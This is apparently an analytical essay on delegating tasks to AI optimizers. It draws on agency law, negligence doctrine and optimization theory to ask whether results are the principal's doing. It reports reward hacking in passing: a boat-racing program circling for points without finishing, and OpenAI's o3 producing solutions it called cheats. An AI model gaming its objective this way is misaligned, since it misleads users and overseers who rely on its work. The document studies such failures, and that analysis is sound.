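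Video games come closer to a direct comparison between programs and people. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat race that also awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI rewarded the program for points. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, while crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players did on average.

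The players had the same scoring system, but they also knew that the game was a race. The program had only the points to go on, and it had far more practice. People can be just as ruthless when they know that a single measure counts. Speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, have found ways to complete *Super Mario 64* without collecting any of the 70 stars normally needed to open the final level. They found these tricks as a community over many years, which is a very wide search by human standards.

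In a fair test, researchers would tell people that only points count, pay them by the point and give them as much practice as the program. They would also vary the number of options each side could try. If people with many tries also ended up circling the lagoon, breadth would be the likely cause. If people kept finishing the race even when that cost them money, the explanation would have to be what they thought the race was for.

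## What a principal can anticipate, authorise and correct

When OpenAI rewarded its boat-racing program for points, its researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. They did not foresee the lagoon, but if asked, they could probably have foreseen that a program might find a way to collect points without racing. Whether step 5 of the argument from the scale of search is true, that the principal would not have anticipated an extreme solution, therefore depends on what "anticipate" means. Step 5 may also matter less than it seems, because employers are often happy with work they never anticipated, and they dismiss people even for conduct they expected.

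### Three ways to anticipate a solution

A principal can foresee the particular solution, foresee only its kind, or foresee only that something unforeseen will come.

When the clerk does the work, the housing director has a fair chance of foreseeing the solution. People who have learned the same trade tend to think of the same options, as the two football coaches did, so a director who has run housing offices for years might well think of templates herself. She would not foresee their wording, or which questions the clerk would decide to cover. She has hardly any chance of foreseeing the result of the million-candidate search. Just reading the candidates, at ten seconds each, would take her about 16 months of full-time work.

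A principal can foresee the kind of result more easily than step 5 implies. The English health service once set a four-hour limit on waits in emergency departments. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described in 2006 how some hospitals then kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the limit. A director who knew that history could have written down "replies that meet the time target without helping anyone" before either delegate started work.

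The value of such foresight depends on how narrow the kind is. Anyone can foresee that "something goes wrong", but no one can foresee an outcome in every detail. A sensible test is whether the principal could have acted on the description. "Replies that beat the clock" passes, because it gives the director a reason to read a few of the winning procedure's replies before she adopts it. Nearly all the clerk's ideas belong to kinds she could name specifically enough to act on. A million varied procedures probably include some that do not, and the search will favour any of these that score well. Step 5 therefore keeps some force if the search is varied, but much less if it tries a million versions of one template.

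The director has little reason to expect a complete surprise from the clerk, but she should expect one from the machine and may even have chosen it for that reason. She may not know what to look for, but expecting a surprise justifies general precautions, such as trying the winning procedure on twenty applicants first.

### Authority where the instructions stop

A delegate's authority does not depend on how much the employer foresaw, so employers and employees rarely need to settle that question. The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarized the US rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Under section 2.02, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, along with whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. The scope of that authority depends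 on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's words, conduct and objectives when deciding how to act.

An agent who knows what the principal meant must respect that meaning. If the agent doesn't know, they must read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty. According to the Institute's comments, serious consequences for the principal, such as legal liability, can cast doubt on an agent's authority even where the wording leaves room for discretion.

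A solution can therefore be authorised even if the principal did not anticipate it. Suppose the clerk discovers that most late replies are waiting for the signature of a manager who works two days a week, and gets the manager to name a deputy. The director has never heard of this bottleneck, but the clerk still has authority to fix it, because any reasonable clerk would think the director wanted it fixed.

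A principal can also foresee conduct without authorising it. Retailers expect some cashiers to steal and budget for the loss, but no cashier is authorised to steal. Similarly, a director who fully expects somebody to game her target has not permitted it. If the clerk had sent the empty replies, he would have followed her literal words, but he could not reasonably have believed that she wanted them.

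This test doesn't depend on how many options the delegate considered. An empty reply is unauthorised whether it was the clerk's first idea or the machine's millionth. Breadth matters indirectly, because someone has to apply the test to many more candidates. Suppose 1 percent of procedures would be unauthorised, and a check misses one in a thousand of those. With three candidates, the chance that an unauthorised one gets through is about 3 in 100,000. With a million candidates, about ten get through, and one of them is selected if it has the highest score.

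Strictly speaking, the machine has no authority that it could exceed. The Institute's comments treat a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so in law the replies are the housing office's. Rane notes in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that courts have had little sympathy for companies that try to make an AI system responsible for itself. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

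The test in section 2.02 can still help judge what a machine did, because it depends largely on how a reasonable person would read the instruction. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on agency law in a similar way, treating AI agents as raising familiar problems of hidden information, discretion and loyalty. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that are hard to interpret and that act at great speed and scale. A clerk who oversteps can lose a job and a reputation, but it is far from clear what the equivalent would be for a machine.

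Economists analyse these gaps by asking who holds the residual right of control, the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. In most firms the employer holds it, so when the clerk fills a gap, the director can later overrule the choice. Often nobody has to use this right because an unwritten term, like the one that protects the vase, has already settled the matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could work out, as people do, which unwritten terms a community would read into an instruction. Such a system would reject the empty reply even if the director had never imagined it.

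The right to overrule a choice can protect a principal against solutions she did not anticipate, but only if she learns of the choice in time.

### Engineers who knew that they were cheating

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had sold about 11 million cars with such software worldwide over roughly six years.

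Schneier argues in *When AIs Start Hacking* that the human engineers who wrote this software could not have designed it without understanding that it was a cheat. He adds that an AI told to maximize performance and pass the test might arrive at the same design without that understanding.

Behaving well only during the test is a simple idea, so Volkswagen's engineers did not need a vast search to find it. Regulators had also foreseen this kind of solution, but foresight protects a principal only if she also has a check that would catch it. US law already banned "defeat devices", and in 1998 seven makers of truck engines had agreed to a settlement worth about a billion dollars over software that weakened pollution controls on the highway. Volkswagen's version still escaped notice for years because official tests took place in the laboratory.

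Because the engineers knew what they were doing, some of them could object. According to the facts Volkswagen admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, several did, but a manager told them to continue and not get caught. The engineers were also working for their managers against a regulator, much as the tax planner works for a client, so the case is weak evidence about delegates who work against their own principal.

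Schneier's contrast has weakened a little since 2021. In 2025 METR asked OpenAI's model o3 whether one of its cheating solutions fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no in ten out of ten trials. A model can evidently describe a solution as a cheat and still produce it, though this may or may not amount to knowing in the sense that the engineers knew.

### Foreseeability in negligence law

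When a victim sues for negligence, courts have to decide in how much detail the defendant should have foreseen the harm, and the victim will describe the risk broadly while the defendant describes the accident narrowly. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that US courts may consider foreseeability at three points: whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the injury, which lawyers call proximate cause.

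When deciding breach, most courts consider the range of dangers the defendant created, not whether the defendant could have foreseen the exact injury. In one of Abungu's examples, two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but both are equally negligent because they created the same range of dangers. When deciding proximate cause, courts ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk, but they examine the details more closely, and a claim can fail because the type of injury, the victim or the chain of events was unexpected.

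Courts differ most over whether foreseeability matters in deciding duty. Most states consider it, often by examining the particular facts of the plaintiff's injury, but Arizona and Wisconsin no longer do. So negligence law mostly requires people to foresee a kind of harm, but judges disagree on how narrowly to define that kind.

Even careful designers cannot control or predict what an AI system experiences after its release. Scherer worried that courts might therefore treat those experiences as a superseding cause, an intervening event that relieves the original wrongdoer of liability, and that victims might then have nobody to claim from. But Scherer thinks many designers want a system that can surprise them, and those designers will find it harder to argue that its behaviour was unforeseeable.

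This worry is mainly about systems that keep learning. A system that learns nothing after its release has no unpredictable experiences, though its choice among a million procedures may be just as surprising. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law also offers a way round the problem, because where an independent act intervenes, it limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. A court could therefore hold a developer liable for harm from a carelessly released system that the developer knew to exploit gaps in instructions, however odd the particular exploit was.

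Abungu argues that developers create this unpredictability through their own choices. They choose huge neural networks over simpler models because the networks perform better, and in reinforcement learning they specify a reward and let the system explore. Abungu therefore wants courts to accept, when deciding duty, that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Juries would still examine the particular injury when deciding breach and proximate cause.

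One objection is that such complex systems are unpredictable by nature. Abungu replies that ignoring known risks is still a choice. That is convincing as a point about releasing a system, but less convincing as a point about designing one. A decision tree, one of the transparent alternatives Abungu lists, cannot write a useful letter to a housing applicant, so a developer may have to choose between an unpredictable system and no system.

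Rane agrees that developers should bear more of the responsibility, because ordinary users cannot predict AI well. People predict one another from their shared biology, upbringing and culture, and they wrongly expect a machine that writes like a person to behave like one. The paradox in Rane's title is that developers are best placed to discover harmful tendencies but have little incentive to look for them.

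As an example of behaviour that no human would show, Rane cites an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop and stocked it with tungsten cubes. According to Anthropic, an employee had asked for one as a joke. So the idea came from a customer rather than a wide search, and the model lacked a shopkeeper's sense of when a customer is joking.

In the housing office, the developer knows how the system tends to treat gaps in an instruction, and the director knows what her instruction leaves out. Perhaps neither would foresee the empty reply on their own, but they might if they shared this knowledge. Negligence law would give them little reason to share it here, because it mostly deals with more serious harm. Abungu's proposal, for instance, covers only personal injury.

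### Options that only the delegate has

A principal who cannot list what a delegate might do can still ask whether delegating would make her better off on average. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, the answer depends partly on the delegate's reach, or which acts are available to it. A delegate with more available acts than the principal faces different decisions from hers, so she cannot judge it only by how well it would make her own decisions.

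In the paper's example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and the same values. Each opens a box if its average payoff is not negative, and otherwise leaves it shut and gets nothing. The possible payoffs in each box are equally likely:

| Box | Possible payoffs | Average if opened | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
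| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob |

If every box within reach is equally likely to come up, Alice gets 0.67 on average and Bob gets 1.90. (The paper's score also counts missed gains as errors, and lower is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57.) Alice should therefore delegate to Bob, although he is no better than she is at judging boxes. She would still come out ahead if he kept less than 1.23 per box for himself, so delegation can be rational even when the delegate's interests differ from the principal's.

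The paper adds that a delegate's reach can also leave the principal much worse off. If Bob can reach a sixth box that gives Alice a loss of 20, and he likes to open it for reasons of his own, her average falls to −1.75. Delegation would be a mistake if her loss from this box were anything above 5.5.

For the housing director, the empty reply is such a box. She can decide whether to use the machine without foreseeing it, provided she has some idea of how often such boxes turn up and how bad they are. But the boxes in the example turn up at random, whereas the machine chooses the procedure with the highest score. If that procedure is the worst one for her, she will get it every time.

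### Time to correct a mistake

Speed matters separately from breadth because a bad choice does less harm if the principal can reverse it early. Suppose the office has a backlog of 10,000 applications and the first complaint about an empty reply arrives after an hour. By then, a clerk who sends 20 replies an hour has sent 20 empty replies, while the machine has sent all 10,000. The machine would have done so even if it had considered no other reply. Scherer lists the faster response of computers among the ways people could lose control of AI, along with malfunctions, security breaches and flawed programming.

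A fast delegate can also find solutions faster than anyone can respond to them. Schneier asks how many unknown loopholes an AI might find in the world's tax codes, and warns that a government that takes years to change its tax code will not keep up. Ireland closed the "Double Irish" tax arrangement to new companies in 2015 but let existing users keep it until the end of 2020. However, newly found loopholes harm nobody until someone uses them, and a legislature could run the same search on a draft law before passing it.

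In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out how correction relates to speed. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot gradually changes the world to improve a stated objective that mentions only some of these attributes.

Their example is a company that recommends online content and cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the company tells its system to increase only revenue and engagement, which both start at 2, while diversity and well-being both start at about 6.8. If x is the level of the first two and the others stay equal to each other, the total value is

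2x + 2√(50 − x²).

It starts at 17.6 and rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5. Then it falls, and ends at 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that something similar happens with any incomplete objective under certain conditions. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. A robot that keeps optimizing a fixed objective will then eventually push the total value below any given level. (In the example the loss stops at 14.1, because pushing diversity below zero would not free any more resources.)

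The theorem holds whatever method of optimization the robot uses, so it does not depend on comparing many candidates. An employee who pursued only revenue and engagement for long enough would do the same damage, though in practice somebody would probably notice and change the instruction first.

Changing the instruction works in the model too. At each check, the person tells the robot to improve the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. If the robot changes the world at a rate below ε and the time between checks is δ, it moves a distance of less than

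εδ

before the next check. The total value keeps rising as long as this distance is small enough for the current instruction to remain a good one. A robot that works a thousand times as fast therefore needs checks a thousand times as often.

In the recommendation example, the company is best off when revenue and engagement each reach 5, so it should change its instruction then. Once they pass about 6.8, it is worse off than at the start. If the system raises each by 0.1 a day, the company reaches the best point after 30 days and loses everything it gained about 18 days later. At 0.1 a second, those periods shrink to 30 seconds and about 18 seconds.

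This remedy works only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an unmentioned attribute only to improve a mentioned one. Without this assumption, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately. The person must also know which attributes matter most at each check, and the robot must not interfere with the checks. The housing director would have to read some of the replies, because the problem would not appear in her score.

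Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any improvement in a suitable stated objective is then a real improvement, and frequent checks matter less. But it is hard to make a robot preserve many things that nobody has written down.

A delegate can also ask before it acts. A clerk who is unsure whether an acknowledgement counts as a reply can find out from the director in a minute, but the director cannot give a minute to each of several thousand AI agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study agents that share one person's attention. Each agent lacks one piece of information and can search old records for it, do work that does not depend on it, or submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

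Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the records contain the answer, and that each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it if they do. The first search has a 40 percent chance of success. The next search's chance falls to 33 percent after one failure, 25 percent after two and 17 percent after three, so at some point it is better for the agent to ask. An agent with plenty of other work may do well to ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits.

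Deciding which question the person should answer first is harder, because answering one delays the others. Wang and colleagues show that no ranking that scores each task separately is always optimal. Their proposed rule estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its costs were on average 0.07 percent above the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 percent below those of three standard rules.

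Putting questions in a better order helps a person use their attention well but does not give them more of it. Anthropic monitored about a billion agent decisions in August 2026. If one in 100,000 had raised a question, people would have had about 10,000 questions to answer that month. One person answering a question every five minutes, eight hours each working day, would have answered about 2,000.

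The agents in this model also know what information they are missing. The housing search has all the information it needs to count replies sent within two days, so it could compare all its procedures without finding anything to ask the director.

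## Ways to tell whose optimization a result reflects

Once 10,000 applicants have received an empty message, the housing director may well call it the machine's doing. Her deputy could reply that the machine did exactly what she told it to do. They agree about every step of the search, so their quarrel is over what makes an optimization someone's. At least four tests could settle it:

- Under the goal test, a result reflects the optimization of whoever set the objective by which the delegate ranked the candidates.
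- Under the selection test, it reflects the optimization of whoever did most to narrow the possibilities down to this result.
- Under the sensitivity test, it reflects the principal's optimization if it would have been different had her unstated wishes been different.
- Under the endorsement test, it reflects her optimization if she would accept it, once she knew the relevant facts, as what she had wanted.

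The sensitivity and endorsement tests can show that a result isn't the principal's, but they don't show whose it is instead.

### Who set the objective

The best argument for the goal test is that a small change to the objective redirects everything else. Flint (2020) calls a system retargetable if a tiny change makes it head for a different target just as reliably (*The ground of optimization*). A robot that carries a vase to one spot will carry it to another after a few numbers in its memory change, whereas nobody can redirect a ball rolling into a valley that way. The housing search is retargetable too. If the director replaced "replies within two days" with "applicants who don't need to write again", the same program and processors would produce a very different winner.

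The goal test also identifies delegates who work for themselves. The people who bred cobras for the bounty ranked their options by income, an objective the officials paying them had not set. Under this test, the cobra farms reflect the breeders' optimization, even though the bounty gave them the opportunity.

To apply the test, one has to know which objective the delegate actually used. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, try to work this out from behaviour. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. Suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues model how a mouse that wanted the cheese would behave at every level of skill, assuming that it otherwise acts as randomly as possible.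 They take the model that best predicts the real mouse and subtract how well a coin flip predicts it. In bits, the result is

0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.28.

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 1, and one that moved at random would score 0.

With an obedient delegate, an observer has to record the instructions as well as the behaviour. Suppose a courier is told "left" half the time and "right" half the time, and always obeys. Her turns look random to an observer who records nothing else, which gives a score of 0. Recording the instructions too raises the score to 1, because "does as she is told" then predicts every turn.

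A delegate who always did the opposite of what the director wanted would score as high as one who always did what she wanted, although MacDermott and colleagues describe a simple adjustment for this. The score also depends heavily on what the observer records. Someone who measured only the length of the machine's replies might conclude that it was aiming for short ones, when it kept them short only to respond faster.

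Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because the same behaviour can fit several descriptions of a goal, some finer than others. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and all three goals predict the same run. Likewise, "send punctual replies" and "send punctual, helpful replies" predict a clerk's behaviour equally well as long as all her options are helpful. But an observer can look for situations where the predictions differ, such as when the clerk could send an empty reply on time. The measure therefore depends on how the goal is described, but it isn't arbitrary.

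Their point about several agents is harder to answer. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. The same difficulty would arise if a director kept rewriting her instructions while a clerk tried to guess what she would write next.

Even if everyone agrees on the objective, the goal test can't show that anything went wrong. The templates, an odd but excellent procedure and the empty message all count as the director's optimization if the delegate found them by following her objective. It's also unclear how far back to trace the objective. The director may have adopted the two-day target because her city council set it, in which case the empty replies might be the council's optimization rather than hers.

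### Who narrowed the possibilities

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whom none of its programmers could have beaten. They gave it the aim of winning, but that aim is the same in every game and doesn't determine which move to play. It seems natural to credit the moves to Deep Blue, because it ruled out the alternatives. The selection test generalizes this judgement.

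Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) provides a way to measure how much someone ruled out. It takes a set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from worst to best. If a share *s* of the outcomes rank at least as high as the one that occurred, the optimization power is

log₂(1/s) bits.

The machine's winning procedure therefore shows 20 bits if no other procedure ties with it. If 1,000 of the million procedures were versions of the empty message and all scored 100 percent, choosing one of them would show only 10 bits. MacDermott and colleagues found the same pattern with their own measure in a small simulated world. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, an optimal player's score on that measure fell, because success became weaker evidence that the player was aiming for the target.

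The measurement depends on whose ranking one uses. If we rank the same procedures by what the director really wanted, and 99 percent of them would serve applicants at least as well as the empty message, the choice shows about 0.01 bits of optimization instead of 20. The machine was very good at finding punctual replies but almost useless at finding what she wanted. The comparison shows what the result was optimized for, but not who optimized it.

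The number of bits also depends on the set of outcomes one starts from. Yudkowsky points out that a solution can seem obvious to a person and yet be very hard for a chimpanzee to find. People give obvious solutions little credit because finding them takes no apparent effort. If only one in a million randomly assembled procedures would work as well as the clerk's templates, her result also reflects 20 bits of optimization. Her choice among three options accounts for 1.6 of them. The rest came from her experience, which gave her good options to choose from.

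*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares outcomes with a default, such as what would happen if nobody acted. For the housing office, that might mean carrying on as before. Other defaults are just as sensible, and choosing a different one can change the answer about who did more.

If one in 1,000 of the projects the director's staff could take on would speed up replies, she contributes 10 bits by choosing that aim, which is more than the clerk's 1.6 but half the machine's 20. The count could also start a step earlier, when she could have devoted the year to rents or repairs instead. If that decision narrowed the possibilities by another factor of 1,000, her contribution rises to 20 bits and equals the machine's, although the search is the same.

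A deeper objection is that giving the machine all 20 bits because it runs the search assumes the point in dispute, that optimization belongs to whoever carries out the comparisons. Whenever the machine compares two procedures, the director's objective determines which one survives. If she had reversed the objective, the same million procedures would have yielded the slowest instead of the fastest. The director is a little like the player who answers in a game of twenty questions. The questioner does the work, but the other player's yes-or-no answers determine which of a million objects they single out.

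The comparison with the game is imperfect because the player who answers knows the object from the start, while the director didn't know which procedure would win. She supplied the ranking, the record of last year's applications supplied the facts, and the machine combined them. Yudkowsky's measure gives the size of the result but no rule for dividing it among these contributions. He comes close to the problem when he remarks that building Deep Blue was a one-time effort for its programmers, whereas each game is a new problem for the machine.

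Flint doubts that a system always divides into a part that optimizes and a part that gets optimized. Flint defines an optimizing system as a whole that moves towards a small set of target states from many starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. Builders, materials and a blueprint in a sealed chamber form such a system. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it in the morning. A part can be essential to such a system without being "the optimizer". A person without a liver could not earn money, but it would be odd to say that her liver optimizes her bank balance. Flint compares asking which part is the optimizer to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

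Flint's account shows that whose optimization a result reflects depends on where one draws the system's boundary, even though a director is much easier to separate from her delegate than a person is from her liver. The machine, its score and its simulation form a system that reliably moves towards punctual replies. If the system also includes a director who reads complaints and corrects the score, it moves towards well-served applicants, and the empty messages are a disturbance from which it recovers. The account identifies each system's target but doesn't divide credit among the system's parts.

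### Whether unstated wishes would have mattered

The sensitivity test adapts an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, writers in that debate came to agree that keeping a person involved is not enough, especially if the person has to supervise a system that acts far faster than people can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a more demanding standard. Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so it should act differently if those reasons were different.

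The sensitivity test has the same structure but uses the principal's unstated wishes in place of moral reasons, and the two can conflict. Volkswagen's engineers responded to what their managers wanted and ignored the health of the people who would breathe the exhaust. If the managers are the principals, the engineers' software passes the sensitivity test but fails the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that deciding whose reasons count takes a moral judgement, so people who agree on the condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it.

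The sensitivity test keeps the instruction the same and varies the wishes behind it. Two directors might both ask for more replies within two days. One wants applicants to get answers, while the other has a legal duty to acknowledge every application and will have her staff deal with the questions later. A clerk who knew both offices would write templates for the first and set up an automatic acknowledgement for the second. The machine would return the same message to both, and would satisfy the second director only by luck.

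This seems to capture what people value in a good employee. It also doesn't matter how many options the delegate considered, or whether the result was dull or brilliant.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn a similar idea into an experimental procedure. They define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse on icy ground can go left or right but slips to the wrong side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, so heading right succeeds with probability

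0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If the experimenters put the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time, heading right succeeds only 30 percent of the time, so the mouse should switch to heading left if it learns where the cheese usually is. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it is not an agent.

The procedure can also separate goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, because it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. The same test could be applied to the housing delegates. Suppose another office begins to answer every applicant by phone, so that punctual letters no longer help anyone, and both delegates have this information. A clerk who shared the director's purpose would have treated punctuality as a means, and would now lose interest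 in it or at least ask whether the target still mattered. The machine would keep maximizing punctuality, because that was its goal.

However, the procedure treats a person and a robot as a single agent when they pursue exactly the same goal, which Kenton and colleagues call incorrect. So the more closely a delegate shares the principal's wishes, the less we can learn from the procedure about who contributed what. Some people might welcome this, since they think a loyal delegate's optimization is the principal's own.

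The number of agents can also depend on the model's level of detail. In one common type of learning program, one component chooses actions and another predicts how much reward they will bring. Kenton and colleagues show that an accurate model can treat this program as two agents with different goals or, in less detail, as one. Leaving something out of a model can also change the result. If a model of the housing office included punctual replies but not whether applicants got help, the procedure would label punctuality as the clerk's goal too.

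Some systems owe their apparent goals to whoever made them. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because these programs stop adapting once training ends. If such a program sent the empty reply without any search, one might have to trace its behaviour back to a developer whom the director has never met.

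The sensitivity test is too strict on good tools. A calculator gives the same sum whatever its owner hopes for, and if her instruction is complete, there are no unstated wishes for it to respond to. It would be strange to say that the sum is therefore not the result she wanted. The test also has to exclude wishes the delegate could not have known about. Otherwise even an excellent clerk would fail whenever the director kept a preference to herself.

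### Whether the principal would accept the result

The endorsement test works best for surprising results. AlphaGo's makers had not wished for Move 37 specifically, even tacitly, but once they understood it, they could recognize it as the kind of result they wanted. Similarly, a director could accept a strange procedure that served applicants well, even if they had never thought of it themselves.

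The person approving the result has to be informed. A director who saw only a score of 100 percent would approve the empty replies, but not after reading three of them. A signature on a report is therefore weak evidence that the result passes the test.

The endorsement test resembles ideal preference theories, which define value by what people would want under ideal conditions such as full information. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* argues that human values are complex and difficult to specify, then recommends these theories as a promising basis for machine ethics. The endorsement test avoids part of that difficulty because the director only has to recognize what she wants, not write it all down.

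But endorsement is better evidence of a result's quality than of its origin. If a storm blew down a shed that the director had long wanted to remove, she would gladly accept the outcome, but nobody would call it her optimization. Conversely, if the clerk's templates failed because half the staff fell ill, the director would not accept the resulting backlog as what she wanted, even though it came from a faithful attempt to carry out her project.

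It's also hard to say how much the director should know. If she learned everything relevant, she might change her aims, and the test would measure the result against wishes she didn't have when she set the task. A delegate that explains its own work can influence which facts she considers relevant.

### Four cases

Two further cases help show where the tests disagree. In one, a team of 20 people who know why applicants write spends a year comparing 10,000 suggestions from housing offices around the country. The team chooses a phone line that gives applicants an immediate answer, which nobody in the director's own office would have suggested.

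In the other, a courier has to travel between opposite corners of a 20-by-20-block street grid. She asks a program for the quickest legal route and really does care about nothing else. Even without detours, she has about 138 billion routes to choose from.

The table assumes that the principal's instruction contributes 10 bits in every case and that the delegate's result is a unique best choice.

| Case | Goal test | Selection test | Sensitivity test | Endorsement test |
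|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk compares three options | Director | Director, by 10 bits to 1.6 | Passes | Passes |
| Team compares 10,000 | Director | Team, by 13.3 bits to 10 | Passes | Passes |
| Route-finder with a complete objective | Courier | Route-finder, by 37 bits to 10 | Fails, but nothing is unstated | Passes |
| Search among a million with a gap | Director | Machine, by 20 bits to 10 | Fails | Fails |

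Under the goal test, every result reflects the principal's optimization. The clerk and the team also considered whether applicants would get a useful answer. The director had not written that down, but they did it to serve her aim. The machine that sent the empty replies followed her stated objective more strictly than the clerk or the team did.

The selection test groups the human team with the two machines. Most people would probably still call the phone line the director's project, just as they would call a warehouse the firm's. The test also assigns the route-finder a larger share than the machine that sent the empty replies, even though the courier got exactly what she wanted. It does not distinguish the search that served its principal from the one that failed her.

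The route-finder can achieve its 37 bits without examining 138 billion routes one at a time. Once it knows the quickest way to a crossing, it can ignore every slower way of getting there, so it needs to deal with at most 441 crossings. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected early on that the measure ignores the number of trials. A delegate can therefore contribute many bits with rather little work.

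The clerk and the team pass the sensitivity test because they would have chosen differently for a director who only needed to acknowledge applications. The team passes because of how it chose. If it had sorted all 10,000 suggestions by reply time and adopted the first one without reading it, it would have failed as the machine did.

Few real objectives are as complete as the courier's. If she also disliked unlit alleys but hadn't said so, the quickest route might lead through one. The route-finder would then fail the sensitivity test for a reason that matters to her, and might fail the endorsement test as well.

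### Responsibility

Identifying whose optimization a result reflects does not settle who is responsible for it. A dog's owner often has to pay when the dog bites a visitor, even though the owner didn't plan the bite. The housing director carelessly put a procedure into use without reading a single reply, and that decision was hers even if the empty message was the machine's optimization. The tribunal in the Air Canada case did not need to decide whose optimization the chatbot's answer reflected in order to assign responsibility.

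Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deal with this partly through a separate condition, which they call tracing. It rests on the idea that people can be responsible for something they could not control at the time if they were responsible for an earlier choice that led to it. The usual example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to brake in time but chose to drink before driving. Tracing requires at least one person who designed or uses a system to have a proper moral understanding of what it does. That person could be the director or the developer, whichever contributed more bits.

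Responsibility also doesn't divide up the way bits do. If the machine's share of a fixed number of bits goes up, the director's goes down. But two people who rob a bank together can each be fully responsible for the robbery, even if one did more of the planning. Likewise, the developer could be responsible for the empty replies without making the director any less responsible.

Someone can also be the source of an optimization without being to blame for its consequences. If the courier's route takes her over a bridge that collapses because of a hidden defect, the collapse is not her fault, even though she wanted that route given what she knew.

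## Whether a larger search changes whose optimization it is

The best argument for step 7, which builds on the sensitivity test, is that a result is the principal's optimization to the extent that her wishes explain it, including wishes she never stated. When a human delegate compares a few options, shared habits and norms settle what she left unsaid. The clerk's templates contain answers because the clerk and the director both know that applicants want answers. In a wide search, the machine settles such matters by whatever raises the score, and its replies are empty because writing takes time. So the director's wishes explain less of the result as the search widens.

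A small calculation shows how this could happen. Take the two directors from the sensitivity test, who give the same instruction. One wants applicants to get answers, and the other only has to acknowledge their applications. Suppose a delegate knows both offices and comes up with ideas as the clerk would. For the first director, one idea in 10,000 is an empty message. For the second, every other idea is. The delegate then chooses by punctuality alone, and an empty message always scores highest. The chance that each director gets an empty message is:

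| Ideas compared | Director who wants answers | Director who wants acknowledgements | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 50% | 50 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 87.5% | 87 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 100% | 90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% | 37 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 100% | Almost 0 |

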